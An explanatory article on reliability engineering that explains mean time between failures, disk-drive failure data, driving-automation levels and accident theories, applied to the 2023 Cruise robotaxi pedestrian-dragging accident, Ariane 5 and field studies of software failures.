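# Why complex software systems fail in deployment, and how mean time between failures applies to autonomous systems

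## What does mean time between failures measure?

Mean time between failures (MTBF) measures reliability. It is the total time that a group of systems has operated, divided by the number of failures in that time. If a hundred pumps run for a thousand hours each and fail four times in total, their MTBF is 25,000 hours. Makers of disk drives print MTBF on data sheets, and some developers of self-driving cars use it to specify how often a car may fail. The measure matters for complex software because a system can perform well in a demonstration, and each of its parts can work, yet it can still fail too often once the public depends on it. To judge its reliability, people have to count failures over a known amount of use, and they can agree on the count only if they first agree on what a few terms mean.

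### Faults, failures and safety

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a coding error or a wrong requirement. A failure is an event in which a system does not do what its users require of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places an error between the two: a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not reach the outside. For example, a fault in how a calendar program handles leap years is dormant almost all the time. On 29 February it becomes active and produces a wrong date in memory, which is an error. A failure follows only if the wrong date reaches a user. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described the job badly. By this definition, a car that follows its written rules into a flooded underpass has failed, even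 if its code matches the design.

Reliability is continuity of correct service, while availability is readiness for correct service. A system can be available without being reliable. A web server that crashes every hour and restarts in one second is available more than 99.9% of the time, but its MTBF is one hour. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or the reverse. A delivery robot that halts on an empty pavement whenever a sensor flickers is unreliable but fairly safe. A car that runs for ten years before losing its brakes at speed is reliable for those ten years but unsafe throughout.

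Engineers also classify failures by cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance and occurs at different times in identical units, so one bearing in a batch may fail after two years and another after nine. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design or software and recurs in every unit exposed to the same conditions. Software does not wear out, but if one copy of a program misreads a certain road sign in low sun, every other copy will misread it too.

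Software can have a failure rate because the conditions that trigger its failures occur at irregular times. If triggers such as low sun on that sign occur at a steady average rate, so do the failures they cause. The failure rate therefore changes when either the program or its surroundings change.

### From a failure rate to a chance of survival

The failure rate is the number of failures per hour or per mile. If the rate is constant, the MTBF is its inverse, so one failure per 10,000 hours means an MTBF of 10,000 hours. The chance that a unit runs for a given time without failing can be derived from this rate.

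Let R(t) be the share of units still working at time t, and let λ be the constant failure rate. In a short interval dt, a share λ·dt of the survivors fails, so R falls at the rate dR/dt = −λR. All units work at the start, which makes R(0) = 1, and the solution is R(t) = exp(−λt). The average life is the area under this curve, which equals 1/λ. Writing MTBF for 1/λ gives

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

Setting t equal to the MTBF gives exp(−1), so a unit has only about a 37% chance of running for one MTBF without a failure. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives an example with a rate of 0.01 failures per hour, which means an MTBF of 100 hours. By 100 hours, 63.21% of units have failed. Under the same model, half of units fail by 69% of the MTBF, about 90% survive for a tenth of it, and about 5% last three times the MTBF.

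The model assumes that age makes no difference, so a unit that has run for 50,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Many products do not behave like this. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* describes the usual pattern as a "bathtub" curve. The failure rate is high in the first weeks or months as manufacturing defects show up, levels off for most of the product's life, and climbs again as parts wear out. The constant-rate model suits the flat middle of the curve, as well as failures caused by outside events that occur at a steady rate, such as cosmic rays striking a chip.

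A fuel-pump example in the same handbook shows how much assuming a constant failure rate can matter. The pumps run 800 hours a year and wear as they age, and about 30% of them fail within five years. Their mean life is roughly 7,200 hours. A constant failure rate with the same mean would predict that about 43% fail within five years, and about 10% in the first year, compared with about 3% under the wear model. Because such different failure patterns can have the same mean, HBK's *Limitations of the Exponential Distribution for Reliability Analysis*, an article from a test-equipment firm, cautions that anyone who quotes an MTBF alone has almost always assumed a constant rate, whether or not the data support one.

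Predictions that assume a constant failure rate have been badly wrong. The National Academies' *Appendix D* traces the history of MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics. Its 1965 edition assigned every integrated circuit of one broad type the same constant rate of 0.4 failures per million hours. When engineers later extended the handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted an MTBF of 13 seconds.

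### The million-hour disk

Disk drive data sheets usually state a mean time to failure, the term for items that owners replace rather than repair. If the failure rate is constant, this equals the MTBF. A typical rating in the 2000s was 1,000,000 hours. eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* (2007) noted that this is a little over 114 years, at a time when hard drives had existed for about 50 years.

Manufacturers arrived at an MTBF of a million hours, more than a century, by pooling the running time of many drives. A thousand drives that each run for a thousand hours, about six weeks, accumulate a million hours, and one failure in that time gives an MTBF of a million hours. The figure measures how often drives fail during their working life, not how long that life lasts. Makers gave these drives a nominal life of five years. MTBF is more useful when converted to a yearly failure rate. A drive that never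 switches off runs 8,760 hours a year, and 8,760 divided by 1,000,000 is about 0.88%. An owner of 10,000 drives should therefore expect about 88 failures a year, and an owner of 100,000 should expect one about every ten hours.

*Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) compared such ratings with records of about 100,000 drives from supercomputing sites and internet services. The drives were rated at 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 hours, which implies that 0.58% to 0.88% would fail each year. Among drives less than five years old, owners replaced an average of 3.01% a year, and the rate varied from 0.5% to 13.5% between groups of drives. The average is 3.4 times the 0.88% rating and corresponds to an MTBF of about 290,000 hours.

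Part of the gap arises because Schroeder and Gibson counted replacements, which is what the owners' logs recorded. Each owner decided when a drive was bad, often by reading every sector and rejecting the drive if any read took too long. One manufacturer told the researchers that it found nothing wrong with 43% of returned drives. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the rates in most groups were still more than twice the data-sheet figure after the researchers cut them by 43%.

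Conditions of use probably explain more of it. Manufacturers based their ratings largely on accelerated stress tests, which assume a certain temperature, workload and standard of handling. A real machine room may differ in all three. In the records, SATA drives did no worse than SCSI and Fibre Channel models, though they were cheaper, which is some evidence that the surroundings mattered more than the type of drive.

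Replacement rates also rose with age. In one cluster with a five-year log, the rate rose almost continuously, reaching seven to ten times the rated value in the fourth and fifth years, without the flat period that the bathtub curve predicts. Failures were not independent either. A constant-rate model fitted to that cluster gave a probability below 0.0024 of seeing 20 or more replacements in a month, but nearly a fifth of all months had that many. Two drives failed within the same hour four times as often as the model predicted, which is a problem for storage systems that can survive losing one disk but not two.

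The rates leave out the largest single event in the records. In October 2006, one site had 11,000 drives replaced because a lubricant had broken down and the recording heads were flying too high above the disks. This was a systematic failure, with one cause across a whole population of drives. The site's data did not record the replacements as failures, so the rate for those drives is an unremarkable 3.3% a year. It would have been close to 100% if the replacements had been counted.

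The disks in the study date from the early 2000s, and the owners chose which records to release, so the 3.01% figure can't be applied to drives sold today. The reasons for the gap apply more generally. The manufacturers and the owners both reported what they called a failure rate, but they counted different events under different conditions.

### Which failures, and per what?

An MTBF is therefore meaningless without a definition of failure, the operating conditions and the unit of exposure. NIST leaves the definition of failure to the reliability engineer and the customer, and its methods treat a fatal brake defect the same as a machine setting that drifts slightly out of tolerance. Jenihhin and colleagues regard defining failure as partly subjective. Engineers can measure how often radiation flips a bit in a chip and trace where the wrong value goes, but they must judge whether the outcome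 counts as a failure and how serious it is, and there is room to argue for a milder classification.

For driving, MTBF depends heavily on what counts as a failure, which might be a late detection of a pedestrian, a takeover by a safety driver, any crash, or a death. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, argues that regulators should define failure before they set an acceptable MTBF. It suggests starting with roughly the MTBF of human drivers. Mobileye treats perception, the detection of objects around the car, separately from driving policy, the decision about what to do next. Perception has a right answer, since two people looking at the same road will agree on whether a car is ahead. Mobileye counts a perception error as a failure only if it inevitably leads to a crash. There is no agreed answer for driving policy, because two careful drivers may disagree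 about whether to yield at a junction, and crawling past every parked van would be safer but would block the street.

Mobileye's distinction is useful, but its definition of a perception failure is lenient. A system that misses a cyclist has not failed under this definition if the cyclist happens to swerve clear, but it would have failed under one that counted every missed cyclist. Both ways of counting are valid, but their results cannot be compared directly.

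MTBF also depends on whether exposure is measured in hours or miles. One failure per 10,000 hours is one per 300,000 miles for a car that averages 30 miles an hour, and one per 600,000 miles for a car that averages 60. A car that moves from city streets to the motorway can therefore double its miles between failures without any improvement in its software. The amount of exposure matters too. One failure in 10,000 hours and a hundred failures in a million hours give the same MTBF, but the estimate based on a million hours is much more reliable.

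A system's MTBF depends on its operational profile, which lists the situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose a driving system fails once per 100,000 hours on motorways and once per 1,000 hours in city streets. If it spends 99% of its time on motorways, its overall MTBF is about 50,000 hours. If it splits its time equally, the MTBF drops to about 2,000 hours. The system is the same in both cases, so a buyer who lives in a city learns very little from the larger figure.

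### Where a driving system is meant to work

An operational profile describes the conditions a system actually meets, while an operational design domain describes the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Regulators also use the concept. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting,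 and other traffic.

A separate six-level scale describes how the person and the machine share the work. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, the engineering society whose terms the industry uses.

| Level | What the feature does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
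| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving within its design domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4, high | Does all the driving within its design domain, and handles its own emergencies | Need not take over |
| 5, full | Does all the driving in all conditions | Need not take over |

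The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for reliability. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the Level 2 example of a traffic-jam assistant that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver monitors everything. A Level 3 system is "eyes-off", meaning that the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the same text, gives the Level 3 example of a feature that drives in heavy freeway traffic but relies on the person to respond to a breakdown. Its Level 4 example drives in a mapped city centre and handles breakdowns itself.

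These roles affect what a crash record measures. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver corrects many of the system's mistakes before they do harm, so the crash rate reflects the combined performance of the driver and the system. If the driver stops paying attention, the same mistakes may become crashes even though the software hasn't changed. A feature's SAE International level depends on the role its design gives each party, regardless of how well either performs it. The levels set no reliability requirement, so two Level 4 features can have MTBFs that differ by a factor of a thousand.

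## Why do systems built from sound components fail?

If a system fails whenever one of its parts fails, its failure rate is the sum of the parts' failure rates. A system of a hundred parts, each with an MTBF of a million hours, would then have an MTBF of 10,000 hours. This calculation leaves out failures that occur while every part works as its designers intended. For example, one part may receive wrong information from another, or a safety feature may work as designed and make matters worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow, the physician Richard Cook, and the engineer Nancy Leveson have each explained how such failures arise, but they disagree about how far designers can prevent them.

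### Perrow, Cook and Leveson

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain it through two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to recover. Perrow held that a system with both properties will have what he called "normal" accidents, which nobody can foresee or prevent because small failures interact and their effects spread before operators can work out what is happening.

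Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, because each one adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a complex, tightly coupled system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

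In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook, who worked on patient safety, sets out 18 short propositions about hospitals, power plants, transport and similar systems. He argues that such systems always contain faults, because removing them all would cost too much and it is hard to see beforehand how a minor fault might contribute to an accident. The systems run in what he calls degraded mode, and they keep working because they have backups and because people work around their flaws. A catastrophe requires several small failures to combine, none of which would be enough alone. The mixture of faults changes constantly as people repair the systems and introduce new technology. Cook presents almost no data for these claims, so they are best treated as hypotheses to check against particular accidents.

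Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) presented her accident model, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) gives a recent version. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a physical process. It chooses them using a model of the process's state, which feedback from sensors keeps up to date. Designers set constraints on the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident occurs when the controls do not enforce a constraint. A broken valve can cause this, but so can missing feedback, a model that no longer matches reality, or a constraint that nobody wrote down.

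Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious sensor signals when they deployed during descent. The software treated these signals as proof of landing, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between them.

A larger example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop, and the liquid reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. Leveson notes that every safety device worked as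 designed until the reactor burst. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both cars accelerated towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then drove forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries,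 and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to analyse the crash, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review how the company had responded. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports. The table shows what the software did during the accident, with times in seconds before or after the car hit the woman.

| Time | What the software inferred | What the car did next |
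|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman would be out of the lane before the car arrived | Accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed the lane |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider one | Moved slightly to the right within its lane and kept accelerating |
| −2.0 | Nothing reliable about the woman, because it had dropped its track of her after the Nissan hit her | Soon resumed gentle acceleration |
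| −0.41 | A collision was imminent | Began to brake and steer 0.16 seconds later, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The woman had hit the side of the car | Came to a brief stop after 1.78 seconds |
| 1.83 | The car should pull over to the outermost lane | Drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip had impaired the car's ability to move accurately | Slowed to a final stop at 8.8 seconds |

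The prediction at −7.7 seconds was correct, since the woman did clear the lane. But the car more than doubled its speed while she was in front of it, which left less time to deal with anything unexpected. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

She came back into the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21 feet ahead of the car. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car took another 0.53 seconds to send the braking command, and had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her. In its public statement on the findings, Cruise called this impact unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation. A human driver could not have reacted in that time, but Exponent accepted that some drivers would have braked or swerved earlier, when they saw the Nissan hit someone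 in the next lane.

The decision to move again depended on where the software placed the woman at impact. It relied on poor tracking data recorded just beforehand. The car's body blocked much of the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to passages of the analysis in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024), the lidar could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a side impact the car was supposed to clear the road, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because it kept the software from registering that the car was already in the outermost lane.

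The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. A camera on its left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended only because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the system diagnosed as a failed wheel-speed sensor and responded to by stopping the car, according to Luu's notes on the lawyers' report. The car could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet.

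Each response was reasonable given its input. Pulling over after a minor knock on the side keeps a road clear, and braking for an unidentified object is sensible. Losing track of the woman did not stop the car from braking, because the software could brake for any occupied space ahead of the car. The loss became dangerous when another function used the tracking data to decide whether the car could move. Nothing required the car to locate her before it moved.

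Exponent reported no hardware or software failure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, nevertheless recorded that Cruise's November 2023 recall of 950 vehicles corrected a software defect. Both statements can be true if Exponent meant that every part worked as designed. Under Avižienis and colleagues' definitions, the rule for moving after a collision contained a fault, and the dragging was a failure.

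Most of the evidence comes from Cruise's side. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture of Cruise. The findings that count against the company, such as the late braking, are therefore more credible than those that excuse it.

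### How the explanations fit the accident

The car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. In Perrow's terms, its tracking, impact classification and pull-over were so tightly coupled that an error in one affected the car's movement before anyone could intervene. Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, which would loosen this coupling.

Cook holds that accident reviews nearly always uncover earlier events that came close to catastrophe. Before the accident, Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews. In August 2023 one of them collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the state then asked the company to scale back its operations. Cook also warns that changes that remove frequent minor failures can introduce rare, serious ones. The pull-over may be an example. Koopman suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis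 blocking traffic could have led Cruise to favour moving a car quickly after a crash, although neither report establishes this.

In Leveson's model, the system lacked a constraint. Koopman states it as a rule that the car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous. In Leveson's terms, the controller acted on a model that no longer matched the road, and feedback from the side camera, which could have corrected the model, had no effect on the decision. Her explanation is the most specific of the three and leads most directly to a design change. But the constraint was easier to write after the accident than it would have been before. Cook makes this point about all accident reviews, since people who know the outcome tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were.

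### Ariane 5

A part can also become unsafe when engineers move it to a new system. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. Engineers had taken it almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running briefly after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

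During the flight, this function tried to convert a value related to horizontal motion into an integer, and the value was too large. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error but protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind, on the assumption that a random hardware failure would be the cause and a backup would take over. The backup ran the same software, so it shut down too. According to BTW Media, the main computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

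Both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units had working hardware when they switched off, and both had followed their specification. The project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem. The unit's years of good service on Ariane 4 were evidence of its reliability only for Ariane 4's operational profile.

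### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Organisational researchers including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and described them as high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with very few accidents. They credited this record to leaders who gave safety as much priority as performance, and to staff who rehearsed for crises and learned from near misses. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people share control over setting the gear that catches the aircraft. If these researchers are right, good organisation can make a complex, tightly coupled system safe.

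Dulac and colleagues reply that the researchers picked systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. On this view, the safety of these systems supports Perrow's argument.

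The safety record is also disputed. Roberts proposed counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business would qualify, since one can imagine a disaster in every second of operation. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same length of operation, and note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

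This dispute shows a weakness in Perrow's theory, which is that it has no agreed measure of coupling. Experts who have studied air traffic control in detail disagree about whether it is tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues argue from features of the design, such as the spacing of aircraft, but neither side offers a scale that would settle the matter. A defender of the theory could therefore classify any safe system as loosely coupled and any unsafe one as tightly coupled, and no accident record could then be evidence against the theory.

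Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, the duplication of parts or checks. Designers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts, and many of these measures reduce complexity. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. The Cruise accident supports their argument, because a short pause would have prevented the dragging whatever caused the tracking error.

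Perrow could answer that there are other interactions nobody has thought of, and for a large system this is very likely true. But knowing that an accident is inevitable tells us little about how often it will happen. An accident that happens on average once in ten years and one that happens once in ten thousand years are both inevitable over a long enough period. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs to know which rate to expect.

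### Is there a root cause?

Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He argues that an accident requires several faults together, so picking out one reflects a social need to assign blame. Some practitioners agree, including John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer who discusses the claim in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail*. He values reviews of outages but warns that naming one cause can create a false belief that the problem will never return. He originally defended the "5 Whys", a method of asking why repeatedly until reaching an underlying cause, but later added a note withdrawing his support.

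Investigators still name root causes. Luu quotes Exponent's finding that the root cause of the Cruise car's second movement was the mistaken classification of a side impact. This finding is a defensible answer to a narrow question, because a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop, and it gave Cruise a specific fault to fix. Investigators can also name a cause and still examine the wider project. The Ariane board attributed the loss to specification and design errors, but it also criticised the project's reviews and tests and recommended changes to both.

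The cause that investigators find depends on the question they ask. Exponent asked why the car moved after it stopped. It would have named a different cause if it had asked why the car was travelling at 18 mph beside a person who had just been hit. The recall, as NHTSA describes it, dealt with what the cars did after a collision, so it would not make a car slow down when another vehicle hits someone in the next lane.

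Cook is right that no single fault was sufficient, but some faults matter more than others because they recur. He argues that an identical accident is already extremely unlikely, since the mixture of faults in a system keeps changing. This argument fits a hospital, where staff, equipment and routines differ from day to day, much better than it fits a fleet of cars, where every car with the same software has the same fault until the company updates it. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event and kept the fleet running. The encounter with the Nissan was rare, but every car in the fleet had the rule that made this one move afterwards.

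### What each explanation predicts

Perrow's theory predicts that of two systems with equally reliable parts and equally careful staff, the more complex and tightly coupled one will have more accidents. It also predicts that safety devices can raise the accident rate if they add enough new interactions. Research on high-reliability organisations predicts that differences in training, authority and priorities will affect accident rates even when the technology is the same. A fair test would compare many similar systems over the same amount of operation, and would need a measure of coupling, which neither side has.

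Cook's distinctive prediction is that if operators routinely compensate for hidden faults, removing the operators should reveal faults that earlier records did not show. A driving system could then have a good record with safety drivers and a worse one without them, even if its software stayed the same. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the Cruise robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian, and perhaps prevented the first impact as well. His later article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), criticises Cruise for prioritising driverless operation while the technology was still developing. This one accident is not enough to establish how often safety drivers had been preventing others.

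Leveson predicts that making the parts more reliable will not prevent accidents that arise from their interactions. A better wheel sensor or a faster computer would not have supplied the missing rule in the Cruise car, and a third identical reference unit on Ariane 5 would have shut down along with the other two. She also predicts that analysts can find many of these hazards from the design, before anyone operates the system. In her method, STPA, analysts map the system's controllers and identify when each command, or its absence, would be dangerous.

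A study of a fertiliser plant provides some evidence that STPA can find problems that HAZOP misses. HAZOP is an established method that looks for the effects of deviations such as "no flow". Experts used it to examine the plant before it opened and produced 436 actions, but they didn't notice that a valve function was missing, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, then applied STPA to the original design information. Leveson reports that this team found the problem with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

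The result is encouraging but limited. It concerns one plant, and one of the study's authors appears to be a developer of STPA. The comparison also favoured STPA, because the plant had already had an accident that HAZOP failed to anticipate. A stronger test would apply both methods to many systems before anyone knew which would fail, then count the failures each missed.

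## How many field failures come from integration and implementation?

Individual accidents show that a system can fail while its parts work, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have collected failures from systems in service and sorted them by origin. Their answers differ widely, partly because each study used different records and its own categories.

### Three origins of failure

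Some failures begin with a wrong requirement. The software meets its specification, but the specification describes the job badly, as it did for Ariane 5's reference units. Others begin with a wrong implementation of a sound design. For example, a program that should retry a failed disk write might only log the problem and carry on. Others come from a mismatch, in which two parts each meet their own specification but were built on different assumptions about what passes between them. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, for which NASA worked in metric units and the builder, Lockheed Martin, in US customary units.

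A fault's origin determines which test would find it. A unit test checks one part against its specification, so it can catch a wrong implementation but will usually miss a wrong requirement in the specification. A mismatch between parts shows up only when they run together on data that exposes their different assumptions. These categories overlap, since most mismatches can also be described as a missing requirement for the connection between the parts.

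### Failures of fault-tolerant computers

An early count of field failures came from Tandem Computers, which sold machines with duplicate hardware for work that could not stop. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems, which had run for over 1,300 years in total. Customers reported 166 failures, or one per 7.8 years of operation. Gray estimated from interviews with some customers that about half of all failures went unreported.

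About a third of the reported failures came from new products with recurring problems. Gray excluded these and failures of disks that had no duplicate, then classified the remaining 107.

| Cause | Share of failures | MTBF for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation and configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment, such as power cuts | 14% | 87 years |
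| Unknown | 3% | not given |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Hardware's share is small because the duplicate hardware worked. Gray calculated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred in the machines, and that fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

Gray's categories record where a failure arose, so they only partly match the three origins. A software failure, for example, could come from a wrong requirement or from bad code. Configuration, which Gray described as getting the right collection of software, microcode and hardware, is the closest category to a mismatch. It accounted for 8% of failures. Maintenance accounted for 25%, but the evidence was usually circumstantial. If a system went down while someone was servicing it or adding to it, Gray attributed the failure to maintenance.

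His data also led to contradictory advice. New and changing systems failed more often, which suggests leaving a working system alone. But another Tandem study found that many outages came from known faults whose fixes customers had not installed. Gray reported that most sites were slow to install changes because they considered them too risky.

### Code that handles errors

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at implementation in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They studied 198 failures of five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers, including Cassandra, HBase and the Hadoop file system (HDFS). They chose the failures at random from serious problems users had reported since 2010, and two people examined each one separately before agreeing on its classification.

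Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of these, or 92%, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal, and then handled it wrongly. The mistakes ranged from trivial to subtle:

- In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or merely logged it, shut down the whole system over a minor problem, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. One such note led to a failure across a cluster of 4,000 machines.
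- In 23%, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it.
- In 34%, the programmers had not anticipated the situation. In one HDFS failure, a machine with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as lost for everyone.

The trivial and easily detected mistakes, 58% of the total, are clearly implementation faults. The HDFS case is closer to a missing requirement, because the server should have verified the damage before acting on a report.

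The 92% figure applies only to the worst failures. Incorrect error handling contributed to 25% of the other 150 failures. Neither figure measures how reliable error-handling code is, because errors that the software handled correctly did not lead to failure reports.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that a unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures, and that 98% would occur on three computers or fewer. The failures were harder to prevent than to reproduce, because most needed two or more events to trigger them, usually in a particular order, and a tester would have had to guess which sequence to try. Aspirator, a program the researchers wrote to search code for the trivial mistakes, provides better evidence for prevention. On nine systems it reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these.

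Gray and Yuan's team reached very different conclusions about whether software failures repeat. Gray examined 132 software faults in the program that manages print queues on Tandem machines. In all but one, a second copy of the program retried the operation successfully. Yuan's team found that 74% of the failures they studied would recur whenever the same events happened in the same order. The samples probably explain the difference. Gray included faults that a retry had fixed before any user noticed, while Yuan's team studied only failures that users reported. Retries tend to remove failures that depend on chance timing, so those that reach users are more likely to be repeatable.

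### Mismatches between working systems

Tang and colleagues counted mismatches directly. They define a cross-system interaction failure as one that involves a discrepancy in how two independently maintained systems interact, when neither system is faulty by its own specification. They exclude dependency failures, in which one system stops and another cannot handle its absence.

In one example, engineers at Google removed a monitor from service, but the monitor kept reporting zero usage for the system that manages user identities. A separate quota system took this zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's resources, which brought down services including YouTube and Gmail. In another example, the file system HDFS recorded the size of compressed files as −1. Spark, a data-processing program, required every file size to be zero or more, so Spark jobs that read compressed files failed.

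The researchers collected 55 public incident reports from three cloud providers: 20 recent reports each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 that Amazon had published. They judged that 11 of the 55 incidents, or 20%, were mismatches. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, and eight also disrupted other services. Even if the 55 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 12% and 32%. The reports contained so little technical detail that the researchers had to rely on their own judgement to classify the incidents.

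Tang and colleagues searched the issue trackers of seven open-source systems for serious problems from the field whose title or summary named at least two of the systems. They found 1,428 and sampled 360. Of these, 120 (33%) were mismatches, 26 were dependency failures, and the other 214 did not involve a failure across systems. The share among all failures is probably lower than 33%, because the sample included only problems that mentioned at least two systems. The paper's introduction gives 37%, which matches the share in an older collection of 105 issues that the researchers used for comparison.

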